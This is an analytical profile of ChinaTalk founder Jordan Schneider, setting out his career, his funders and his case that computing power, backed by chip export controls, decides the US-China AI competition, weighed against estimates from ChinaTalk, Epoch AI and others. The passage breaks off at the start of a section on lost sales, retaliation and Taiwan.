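# Jordan Schneider: career and views on US-China technology competition

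## Schneider's career and how to identify his own views

Jordan Schneider is the founder and editor-in-chief of ChinaTalk, a newsletter, podcast and small research group that covers China, technology and US policy. His central claim, as summarized in ChinaTalk's *Jordan Talks AI with Sebastian Mallaby*, is that the lasting edge in AI will come from compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models) and not from the quality of the models. He supports US export controls on advanced AI chips, has called the Trump administration's crackdown on foreign students a gift to China, and has written about allies and dealings with Beijing. By his own account, he also advises senior US officials, and he credits ChinaTalk with helping to build momentum for sharper export controls.

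### From Yale to Beijing

Schneider was in Yale's class of 2013, according to Yale Daily News (2023), and earned a history degree that included a good deal of ancient Greece and Rome. He told The Browser's *Browser Interviews* that he took no Chinese-language classes at university.

Before going to China, Schneider worked at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and Bridgewater Associates, a hedge fund. In *ChinaTalk*, he introduced David F. Gordon, a former director of policy planning under Condoleezza Rice, as his old boss at Eurasia Group and the person who had taught him the most about American politics.

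Little is documented about Schneider's time at Bridgewater. Yale Daily News gives his title there as research analyst, but neither that article nor the short biographies on think-tank websites give dates or duties. In the Browser interview, he said that he spent his first years after college as a policy analyst and later as a macroeconomic analyst, and that he felt silly writing about US-China relations without knowing anything about China. He named neither employer. The policy job fits Eurasia Group and the macroeconomic job fits Bridgewater, but this is an inference. None of these sources describes him as a China analyst at the hedge fund, and his interview suggests that he gained his China expertise later.

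Schneider worked at Bridgewater before he moved to China, by his own account in *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode from July 2026. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, puts China first, but Schneider replies that in 2017 he was "sick of Bridgewater" and applied for every fellowship he could find that would send him to Asia. Only the Yenching Academy, a master's programme at Peking University, offered him free graduate school. He arrived in 2017, finished in 2019 with a master's degree in economics, and spent about three years in China, where he learned most of his Mandarin.

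### ChinaEconTalk, Kuaishou and Rhodium

The podcast began within weeks of the move. The first episode, *Scott Kennedy on Innovation in China* (Schneider, 2017), is a 23-minute interview released on 21 September 2017. ChinaTalk later described itself as a graduate-school project that started in a Peking University dormitory. The show was first called ChinaEconTalk, and the name suited it. The early episodes in ChinaTalk's feed cover the 19th Party Congress, labour law, dockless bicycles, internet finance and a late-Ming book about swindlers.

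The show began covering AI fairly early. When it joined the Sinica network of China podcasts, Sinica Podcast's *Introducing the ChinaEconTalk Podcast* featured an episode in which Schneider and the researcher Jeff Ding discussed China's AI plans. By then Schneider was also writing a newsletter. DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes it as a weekly set of translations of popular WeChat articles about technology. In March 2019 he won a grant from Emergent Ventures to explain the rise of Chinese technology and its effects abroad, according to the *Jordan Schneider* page in Emergent Atlas, an unofficial directory.

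The two jobs that readers most often associate with Schneider's China work both came after ChinaTalk began. The first was at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company known abroad as Kwai, where he worked while living in Beijing. The biographies that mention this job, such as Lawfare's *Jordan Schneider*, don't give his role or dates.

The second was at the Rhodium Group, an American economic research firm. Schneider (2021) announced on 23 March 2021 that Dan Rosen, Rhodium's founding partner, was now his boss. In ChinaTalk's *Rhodium's Dan Rosen on Hiring Me, 30 Years of China-Watching, Decoupling, Debt*, Rosen recalled noticing that half his team seemed to have been on the podcast. He also said that Rhodium is a for-profit firm with corporate, financial and government clients, not a think tank. Schneider became a senior analyst there and worked on China's technological rise and US-China technology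 relations. He kept ownership of ChinaTalk, said it would stay editorially independent of Rhodium, and planned to produce it on nights and weekends.

Schneider has given two different dates for when he began working on ChinaTalk full-time. In the Rhodium announcement, he said he had already done so for nearly a year and a half, but in *ChinaTalk 2023 in Perspective* he called 2023 his first full-time year. The earlier period looks more like a gap between jobs, since he described 2020 as professionally "very fallow" and said that subscriptions and occasional consulting had carried him through it.

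### From media outlet to research group

By 2023 Schneider had left full-time employment and was living mainly on corporate consulting, for clients he did not name. That year he asked for $150,000 in donations on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects, partly to replace his consulting income and partly to pay a researcher on Chinese AI safety. In his application, *Support for Deep Coverage of China and AI*, he reported that ChinaTalk had part-time staff, more than 26,000 subscribers and a budget of $35,000 a year. He described it as a media outfit rather than a think tank and presented this as an advantage, arguing that think tanks publish too slowly to keep up with AI.

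By 2025 ChinaTalk had 50,000 subscribers and its first two full-time employees, and Schneider was planning a "ChinaTalk Institute" that would grow into a full think tank. ChinaTalk now describes itself as a hybrid of think tank and media outlet. Besides Schneider, it lists four staff who cover subjects including semiconductors, robotics, supply chains and Chinese politics. In July 2026 he said the team had about five researchers.

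He also holds outside posts. CNAS's *Jordan Schneider* lists him as an adjunct fellow in technology and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, in Philadelphia, lists him as a non-resident senior fellow, but its entry is plainly out of date because it still has him at Rhodium. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Jordan Schneider* lists him as an adviser there.

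### Telling his views from those he publishes

Schneider told Yale students in 2023 that his role was to "spotlight and interrogate" the best writing on China's emerging technology. Much of what ChinaTalk publishes is therefore other people's arguments. For example, Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang wrote "DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss", and Venkat Somala wrote "Ban the H20", about an AI chip that Nvidia designed to fit US limits on sales to China. ChinaTalk also invites outside writers to pitch, as Schneider explains in ChinaTalk's *Policy*, his career guide for young analysts. His decision to run a piece suggests he found it worth reading, but he may not agree with its conclusion.

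Schneider's name on a publication is also not enough to show that the views in it are his. For example, the title of one publication that CNAS lists as his includes the opinion that the brute-force method of training AI models is dead, but attributes it to May Habib, the chief executive of an AI company.

Schneider's own views are hardest to identify in interviews, because a host often puts a position to a guest to hear the answer. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan argues for watching computing power instead of data, while Schneider asks how other people came to take AI seriously. Schneider holds a similar view, but the evidence for it comes from his appearance as Mallaby's guest, when he said that data and algorithms would roughly even out between the two countries and that compute would decide what each could gain from AI. In that conversation, Mallaby proposed that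 China's free release of its models is a counterpart to American chip controls. That idea should be attributed to Mallaby unless Schneider takes it up.

Podcast notes are harder to use. In the *ChinaTalk* episode of 16 November 2026, Schneider discussed a new export-control rule with Chris McGuire and Julian Gewirtz, who had both worked on Joe Biden's National Security Council. The notes list the topics discussed, including the idea that export controls need a landmark punishment like the one that BNP Paribas, a French bank, received. They do not identify who argued for it. They do attribute to ChinaTalk the estimate that a loophole for rented cloud computing supplies two-fifths of China's AI compute. Such an estimate belongs to the organisation Schneider edits, and becomes his own once he relies on it in an argument. He has done this with ChinaTalk's compute ratio, which estimates how much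 AI computing power the rest of the world has for each unit available to China.

The safest evidence of Schneider's views is an article he wrote himself or an answer he gave speaking for himself, though transcripts of his answers may contain errors. The transcript of the Mallaby episode is machine-generated, and it gives the annual budget of the US government's AI testing body first as $10 million and later as $10 billion.

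Schneider said in 2023 that it had become basically impossible for people living in mainland China to come on his show, whereas in 2017 or 2018 he could still discuss trade policy with Chinese academics. Listeners now hear about Beijing's thinking mostly from people outside China.

### Who pays for ChinaTalk

ChinaTalk publishes a list of past funders without amounts or dates:

| Type of support | Names on ChinaTalk's list |
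|---|---|
| Grants | Coefficient Giving, Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, the Andrew Marshall Foundation, CSIS, Anthropic, the US-Japan Foundation |
| Corporate sponsorship | Cognition, Accenture Federal Services, Cape, ElevenLabs, The Innovation Alliance |

An earlier appeal for support also included thanks to Schmidt Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. According to a notice in the career guide, its sponsor was 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice on reducing risks from AI. Public figures are available only for the Manifund money. Schneider received $37,567, about a quarter of what he had asked for.

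No chipmaker is on the list, and Anthropic has the clearest commercial stake. It sells access to its models, and Schneider told Mallaby that cheap Chinese models only five or six months behind are a significant long-term threat to businesses of that kind. A policy that leaves Chinese developers short of chips would probably help Anthropic. Coefficient Giving (2025), called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, sells no chips or models, but it is a major philanthropic funder of work on AI risk and so has an interest in how governments handle the technology. Cognition and ElevenLabs sell AI products, so they have a less direct interest in the price and supply of computing power.

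None of this shows that a funder shaped an argument. Schneider's interest in the subject came before most of the grants, which is some evidence that the money didn't draw him to it. He published a long essay on the Commerce Department's October 2022 chip controls while he still had a day job, and in the 2023 application he reported no outside funding at the time. There is no public evidence either way on whether later money affected his emphasis.

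Joel Becker, who donated through Manifund, was worried about an AI race. He wrote that funders concerned about AI risk were scared of anything resembling one, but he backed Schneider because he thought Schneider's work would improve information rather than encourage racing.

### The technical terms in his arguments

Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, which data centres link together in large numbers. A company can buy chips or rent time on somebody else's, so a country's firms can use more compute than the chips inside its borders provide.

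Developers use compute for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters or "weights", until the model's outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do tasks. Developers pay for training before the model has any customers, and their inference costs grow with every user. Schneider relies heavily on this difference. He told Mallaby that training a model takes far less compute than delivering it at scale, so a lab might match its rivals' models and still be unable to serve many people.

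The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access over the internet, while anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Open-weight models complicate any count of national computing power, because an American cloud company can run a Chinese one on its own chips. China's shortage of compute then doesn't limit customers who use the model through that company.

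Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Ordinary customer access can be enough. Stealing a model outright means obtaining its weights, which is a computer security problem.

Export controls are government rules that ban the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them in the United States. The first controls on AI chips covered physical shipments to China, so Chinese firms could still rent the same chips in other countries. The November 2026 rule addresses that gap by requiring licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and by capping the compute that Chinese firms may rent. It does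 not cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese firms might rent chips in Virginia instead of Malaysia.

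## Computing power as the measure of the AI race

In July 2026, Schneider told Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that Chinese models were about six months behind American ones, but that computing power would matter more in the long run. He estimates that the rest of the world has 10 to 13 times as much computing power as China, and he expects that ratio to hold for five years.

The gap between US and Chinese models has been much less steady. Schneider put it at 18 months after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, then nine, then 12, then about six. Chip factories take years to build, and he said he could count them and their tools, which gave him a lot of confidence about the next three to five years.

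### The premises

Schneider expects data and algorithms to even out between the US and China because China can produce or copy both. It has plenty of people to label data, and its labs can pay people with doctorates to write training examples, as the American data company Mercor does. If one side gets ahead, the other can copy its methods, rebuild its data sets or steal its model weights. He made a similar point earlier, in ChinaTalk's late 2024 discussion *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, where he doubted that any organisation could keep all its secrets from China indefinitely.

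The record so far suggests that copying works but takes time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap would probably have closed by now if copying were easy, or grown if it were impossible.

Copying may be getting harder, though. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an essay on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) writes that American labs are trying harder to stop distillation. Anthropic said in February that teams linked to three Chinese labs (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Qi writes that American labs also use their own best models to develop the next ones, and cites an estimate by METR, an independent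 evaluator, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably mainly for this reason.

If that continues, a lead in models could become a lead in the speed of research, and copying last year's model would not make up for it. Schneider's premise would then be wrong, but his conclusion might still hold, because automated research also runs on chips. Lennart Heim of RAND made this point in the 2024 discussion when he said that a lab with ten times the compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

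The next premise is that inference takes far more compute than training. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a pair of 2026 ChinaTalk articles, Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China would need for the AI work it appears to do. He measured them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. He estimated that inference would need about 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. That is some 2.1 billion chip-hours a year, about seven times the 298 million he estimated for training. At that rate, China's inference uses as many chip-hours every 12 hours as DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model.

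The premise looks right for China as a whole, although Corvino guessed at several categories and included video surveillance and recommendation feeds as well as chatbots. But he also concluded, in tension with Schneider's view, that China may have ample compute for its users and still struggle to train the next generation of models, because training needs the best chips and China has few of them.

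Demand for inference is rising quickly, which supports Schneider's case. He noted in 2024 that a model that "thinks" for ten minutes before answering occupies chips for far longer than one that replies in seconds. Epoch AI has since found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reported in May 2026 that compute shortages were holding back Chinese AI.

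A country gains more from running more AI only if it has useful work for the extra chips. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, said in the 2024 discussion that renting AI chips reportedly cost less in China than in the United States, which could mean that Chinese demand was weak. The newer reports of shortages make weak demand less of a concern now.

### What the ratio counts

The 10 to 1 ratio compares China with the rest of the world combined, so it overstates the lead of the United States alone. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Schneider asked Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, whether a measure of national power should count only the chips in the United States or in American-owned data centres. McGuire replied that the United States had well over half of global compute. Given the 10 to 1 ratio, that share would give the United States at least 5.5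 times as much computing power as China.

Schneider gave no breakdown of his figure on the podcast, but ChinaTalk has published a count of China's chips. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk added up sales records, smuggling reports and estimates of rented computing power:

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
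| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million |

Zakaria compared this with an Epoch AI estimate of 20 million chips worldwide. About 1.8 million chips are inside China, and about ten times as many are elsewhere. If rented chips count as China's, the ratio falls to about 6 to 1. Schneider said his figure covered access to cloud computing as well as chips, so it looks too high by ChinaTalk's own published count, unless he was using newer numbers. Zakaria's 90 per cent range for China's total, from 1.8 million to 4.8 million, implies a ratio between 10 to 1 and about 3 to 1.

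Corvino, working independently, also arrived at 2.8 million, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his figure depends on his assumption that 20 per cent of China's chips are in use at any moment. He would have reached 5.6 million if he had assumed 10 per cent, and 1.9 million if he had assumed 30 per cent. The amount of smuggling is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates it at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, which would lower the ratio for chips inside China to about 9 to 1.

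The unit also measures arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* explains that inference often depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The H20s China bought, about 1.5 million of them, add only 224,000 to Zakaria's total, even though he thinks an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. On the other hand, weaker networking and software make Huawei's chips less useful than their specifications suggest. The ratio is therefore a rough guide to how many users each side can serve, which is what Schneider cares about most.

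### Whether the ratio can last five years

Schneider bases his forecast on what TSMC, Samsung and Intel can manufacture compared with Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI's independent estimates for 2026 show an even wider gap than his ratio. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is a ratio of roughly 25 to 1 in computing power, excluding other chip designers on both sides. Adding this year's production to ChinaTalk's count would raise the ratio for chips inside China to about 15 to 1, if China obtained no more foreign chips.

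Huawei's main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about Chinese manufacturing. It estimated that SMIC's advanced production lines could make tens of millions of Huawei's AI processor dies a year if they made nothing else. But a die only does the calculations and needs memory to go with it, so spare capacity at SMIC would not remove the shortage that Epoch AI describes.

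On this evidence, Schneider's five-year forecast looks cautious about Chinese production. The bigger risk to the forecast is that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent more foreign chips. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis estimated that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### A worked example

Suppose both sides have equally good models, the rest of the world has 1,000 units of compute and China has 100, and each unit completes one task an hour.

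| Case | Rest of the world, tasks per hour | China, tasks per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal efficiency | 1,000 | 100 | 10 to 1 |
| Chinese systems become twice as efficient | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Everyone adopts the improvement | 2,000 | 200 | 10 to 1 |

Doubling China's efficiency would halve the gap, but to catch up fully China would need a tenfold improvement that nobody else could use. This seems unlikely for improvements in the models themselves, because Chinese labs publish their weights and anyone with more chips can run the same efficient models on them. Improvements in software written specifically for Huawei's chips would spread less easily.

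The example counts tasks but ignores their value. People usually use scarce compute for their most valuable work first, so ten times as many tasks would probably bring less than ten times the benefit.

### How Chinese AI companies pay their way

Schneider sees Chinese AI as a contest between companies, paid for mostly by Chinese investors and large technology firms. He counted 15 to 20 companies building models. One is Meituan, a food-delivery business. He said its chief executive is building models basically because he is rich and thinks AI is cool. Foreign investment has almost disappeared. Schneider described the state's attitude from 2018 to 2025 as something like benign neglect, with little interest in the models beyond their output on politically sensitive subjects.

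Schneider said that firms such as Zhipu and MiniMax earn around $150 million a year, which he called pathetic next to the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic. Selling software in China has always been difficult, and the labs also give away much of their work. He said that they first released open weights because their models were not very good and nobody would have tried them otherwise. The summary of Unsupervised Learning's December 2025 podcast, *Jordan Schneider, Host of China Talk, on AI Race*, gives the same explanation. Xi Jinping endorsed openness as national policy only later, in a July 2026 speech.

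Schneider cites DeepSeek as a lab that may not need a business for a long time. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, pitches it to investors as a science project and tells them not to expect products. Schneider compared this with DeepMind's early years and thought it could work, since DeepSeek has already shown what it can do and Amazon's investors put up with years of losses. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, his colleague Irene Zhang said DeepSeek had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) from investors including Tencent and several state funds, while Liang put in 20 billion yuan to keep control. Zhang thought Liang could have taken much more from the state if he had wanted to.

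Schneider was more sceptical about Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, which he compared to OpenAI as it was in 2021, "all fun and games until you really need to have a business". Zakaria had asked him why, if compute matters so much, the model gap was not growing. Schneider answered that a shortage of compute affects business as much as training. He said a lab with good researchers and enough chips to train a model can stay close behind the leaders, but it can't earn what Anthropic earns without the chips to serve customers. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and poorer labs get by because they use their compute more efficiently.

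### Free models and the Belt and Road comparison

Mallaby suggested that Beijing was pursuing an AI version of the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of building roads, railways and ports abroad. Schneider found the comparison weird. A port or a railway ties a country's trade to China for decades, and its owner can charge for using it. A company that downloads a free model can alter it or replace it with another. He contrasted free models with telecoms equipment, since a country that buys from Huawei is locked in.

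He also doubted that China could export the hardware to go with its models. He said Huawei's scarce chips are worth more to China at home than in a data centre in Zambia, though Europe might be an exception if Chinese companies could earn more there. He argued that a government that no longer trusts the United States has a better reason to build its own AI than to trust China, although he admitted that smaller countries might lack the talent to do it.

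Some of his colleagues' remarks complicate this. Lily Ottinger said in *Kimi and Xi* that a Chinese company was helping Kazakhstan build a national AI system. Such a contract could create ties that a download does not. Zakaria noted that Kimi K3 needs about a dozen high-end chips, costing a couple of million dollars. Many users will therefore depend on whoever hosts the model, but if Schneider is right about China's chip shortage, the host will often be a non-Chinese company.

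### Chinese models on American clouds

Mallaby bases his main objection on the fact that a Chinese model running on an American cloud can take customers from OpenAI or Anthropic, no matter how few chips China has. Schneider replied that this threatens the labs' business today, while the compute ratio is for assessing national power over ten years.

He went further in *Kimi and Xi*, saying that AI development would probably slow a little if free Chinese models kept the labs from making large profits. But he said the world outside China would still have ten times as many AI agents at work, and their users would no longer pay the labs a "tax", perhaps a third of which goes back into research. He sees raising productivity as the purpose of AI and the labs' profits as secondary.

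This argument is persuasive about who benefits from using AI, but less persuasive about how the ratio will change. In the conversation with McGuire, Schneider described how much global capital was pouring into Nvidia's chips. If free models destroyed the profits that investors expect, some of that money might stop. Cloud companies would still need chips to run the free models, so the effect could be small. When Zakaria asked what would happen if neither the closed labs nor the open ones could make money, Schneider said only, "I think they'll figure it out."

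He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to set prices that gave customers little reason to leave. Mallaby argued that Kimi K3 was cheap per token but not per completed task. Schneider wanted to wait until the weights were released, because Microsoft might run the model more cheaply than Alibaba, which would strengthen Mallaby's objection. By December, according to Qi, some OpenAI and Google models had become competitive on cost per task as well as ability.

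### The model gap at the end of 2026

The threat to the labs also depends on how close the Chinese models are. Schneider's estimate of a six-month gap was reasonable in July, just after Kimi K3's release. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap within weeks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind, and probably six.

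Official testers rated Chinese models less highly. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, placed DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). CAISI's joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found K3 well below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

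The American lead seems to have grown since then. Qi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 and ranks twelfth. Some of that difference comes from harder tests the firm introduced in October, since the same Kimi model ranked fourth on the previous version. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) puts the gap at only 11 to 12 points, and reports that K3.1 Pro matched an American model on a different index within 93 days. Points do not convert neatly into months, but Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned in late November that the gap could reach nine months. A range of three to nine months covers most of these estimates. If the gap is widening, it has changed direction three times since ChatGPT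 came out.

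## The case for chip export controls and the objections to it

Schneider's forecast of a lasting lead in computing power assumes that Chinese firms can't simply buy the chips they lack. *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (Welch and Schneider, 2024) gives his four-step case for stopping them. He argues that the United States is in strategic competition with China, and that chips and AI will shape the century. He also argues that of AI's three ingredients (data, algorithms and hardware), hardware gives democracies their best chance of a lasting advantage, and that only aggressive government intervention can preserve that advantage.

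A critic could accept all of this and still oppose the controls. For the policy to make sense, advanced chips must add materially to Chinese power, China must be unable to replace them soon, American officials must be able to enforce the rules, and the benefits must exceed the costs. Schneider has defended each of these claims, mostly while reacting to particular decisions:

| Date | Decision | Schneider's view |
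|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad limits on AI chips and chipmaking tools for China | "Excellent" |
| October 2023 | Update covering more chips and tools | Late, but closed major loopholes |
| December 2024 | Limits on advanced memory and foreign-made tools | C+ at best |
| April to August 2025 | H20 banned, then allowed for 15 per cent of sales | Washington should have asked for more |
| May and November 2025 | Chip deals with Gulf states | Keep the chips in democracies |
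| December 2025 | H200 sales to approved Chinese customers | Opposed |
| June 2026 | Foreigners barred from Claude Fable 5 | Some sympathy, but worried about investment |
| November 2026 | Limits on renting chips abroad | None on record |

The 2022 controls were unusually ambitious. In ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, the economist Martin Chorzempa pointed out that Chinese firms could already make chips at the level where the limits began, and he saw the limits as an attempt to push China backwards. Schneider mostly asked questions in that episode, but two years later he praised the controls because officials had acted before ChatGPT came out and had used their legal powers creatively.

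### Chips and Chinese power

In December 2025, on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* about the H200, Schneider argued that the chips were vital to military competition and that stronger Chinese rivals would hurt American industry for decades. He was baffled that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AI would transform every industry but played down what it could do for China's armed forces.

Schneider's evidence of military use comes mainly from press reports, which he discussed in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* on the H20 in August 2025. One described a Chinese army tender for H20s. Others, which he thought came from US intelligence, said engineers at Alibaba and ByteDance had helped China's security ministry organise stolen files on Americans with security clearances. He said he used to worry less about this but now found it preposterous to think Beijing couldn't use data centres on its own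 territory however it liked.

These reports are decent evidence that the Chinese state wants the chips and can get access to them, but they give little indication of how many it needs. A small number would be very hard to block. Schneider raised this problem in 2022, when he asked whether a laboratory making one wafer of chips a day could supply China's missile programmes. If it could, he said, the controls were really about economic competition. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip analyst, replied that a modern military needs chips at scale. Another analyst, Jay Goldberg, expected China's army to buy advanced chips through shell companies anyway.

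The military case is therefore stronger for work that needs thousands of chips, such as sifting intelligence, than for weapons that need a few. The chips' location also matters for military use. Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told Schneider that Chinese agencies can't put classified data on a public cloud in Malaysia. Schneider agreed that this was probably Beijing's main reason to want chips in China, since using chips in Malaysia is only "10%-annoying" for a company training a model.

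The case for controls also depends on how soon AI becomes important. Lennart Heim said that if AI was not decisive within four or five years, selling H20s would hardly matter, because chips improve so quickly that nobody would care about the H20 by then. He opposed the sales because he thought AI might be a very big deal sooner than that. Schneider accepted that anyone certain that AI has no strategic value should sell freely, but he complained that the administration promised AI dominance and sold the chips anyway.

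### Chinese self-reliance

Nvidia has said that restrictions cut its share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 per cent. Schneider answered that the market had shrunk, so a rival such as Huawei would hold a much larger share of it even with the same small output. Heim cited Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's figure of about 200,000 AI chips for Huawei's 2025 production, compared with about 10 million for American firms. He also cited projections that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s, five times Huawei's output.

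The main objection is that controls make this weakness temporary. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has to help Huawei improve. *Nvidia CEO’s exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, cites Chinese experts who expect tighter controls to prompt more innovation at home.

Sales of chipmaking equipment are better evidence for the objection. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Schneider in 2024 that China's share of the big equipment companies' sales had risen from about 30 per cent to the high 40s since the first controls. Greg Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said that Chinese firms had bought three to five years' worth of equipment, although more of it was for older kinds of chip. China had evidently bought faster because it feared the next round of controls.

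Heim replied that China treats its own chip industry as an existential priority and would build it regardless. Demand for smartphones also pushes Chinese factories to improve, which later benefits AI chips. Schneider added that Chinese firms don't need Beijing to tell them that Washington could cut off supplies at any time.

This is a better argument for keeping the controls than for having started them. Heim himself said that Huawei had at some point learned from American policy that it would need its own chips, and that there was no going back. If he is right, the early restrictions probably sped up Chinese self-reliance, but lifting them now wouldn't slow it much.

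Schneider admitted in 2024 that the controls were not slowing China's progress in advanced chipmaking as intended. He blamed delays and concessions to industry, but a critic could blame the policy itself. High-bandwidth memory is a useful test because Korean companies sold it freely to China until the December 2024 update. By August 2025, Heim said, China was struggling to get it, smuggling some, and reportedly asking for relief in trade talks. Memory is still Huawei's main constraint. This supports Schneider's view that a clear ban can work when China can't yet make the product well.

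### Enforcement

Schneider thinks effective export controls are fairly easy to design, at least compared with educating a nation. The government writes the rules and enforces them with billion-dollar fines, following the Treasury's example in the 2000s and 2010s.

The December 2024 update to the chip export controls restricted memory and added about 140 companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. It also expanded the foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to some goods made abroad. Under the expanded rule, a foreign chipmaking tool could fall under US rules if it contained a single chip made with American equipment.

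But the update exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, and the memory ban didn't start for a month. Schneider predicted that planeloads of memory would fly to China over the holidays. Patel defended the delay because sellers had old stock that Nvidia no longer wanted. Patel and Allen both criticised the treatment of CXMT, China's leading memory maker, which stayed off the Entity List. According to Patel, CXMT had got round an earlier limit by relabelling its 17-nanometre technology as 18.5.

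Schneider introduced the discussion by saying "We were not impressed", but Allen was less critical and thought the new rules were undeniably stronger than the old ones. Allen also said that controls needed allied support, or other countries would fill the gap. Schneider disagreed, arguing that the United States could threaten foreign firms with fines and delisting from stock exchanges, and that their machines were too complex to rebuild without American technology. Chorzempa had warned in 2022 that firms with a lot of Chinese business might try such a rebuild.

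Fines deter companies only if they expect to be caught, and Schneider's own evidence suggests that many would not be. He pointed out that it took a private firm's teardown to reveal that TSMC had made chips for Huawei. In a note inserted into Zvi Mowshowitz's ChinaTalk essay *About That AI Middle East Deal*, he recalled learning in 2022 that the Commerce Department had only two people in China for site inspections. BIS had received little extra funding since then, so he concluded that it couldn't seriously inspect data centres. That makes enforcement look much harder than he suggested. A billion-dollar fine would frighten TSMC, but a shell company in Singapore could avoid paying by closing and reopening under another name.

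Heim wrote the note in response to David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who had said that an auditor could visit a Gulf data centre and count the server racks. Heim estimated that a campus planned for Abu Dhabi could hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. SemiAnalysis defended the Gulf deals because they brought in money and electricity and tied the region to American technology. Schneider's recorded view of the deals is brief. In *Doug, Dylan and Jon on Nvidia + Saudi/UAE*, he describes himself as trying to keep the chips "in actual democracies".

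The first approvals were much smaller than the planned campus. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let Humain of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the UAE buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

In May 2025 the government accidentally opened another gap in the controls, as Chris McGuire explained to Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod*. Since 2023 the regulations had covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule replaced that provision with a worldwide licence requirement, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce. Some companies concluded that they could sell Nvidia's best chips to a Malaysian subsidiary of Tencent, for example.

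BIS did not issue guidance to stop this until 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the bureau considered the 2023 requirement to have been in force all along. Schneider called the loophole "serious bureaucratic malpractice" and said that relations with Beijing were no excuse for it. McGuire didn't know how many chips had gone through. He said the government might not know either, because companies that thought they needed no licence had no reason to report their sales.

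### Lost sales, retaliation and Taiwan

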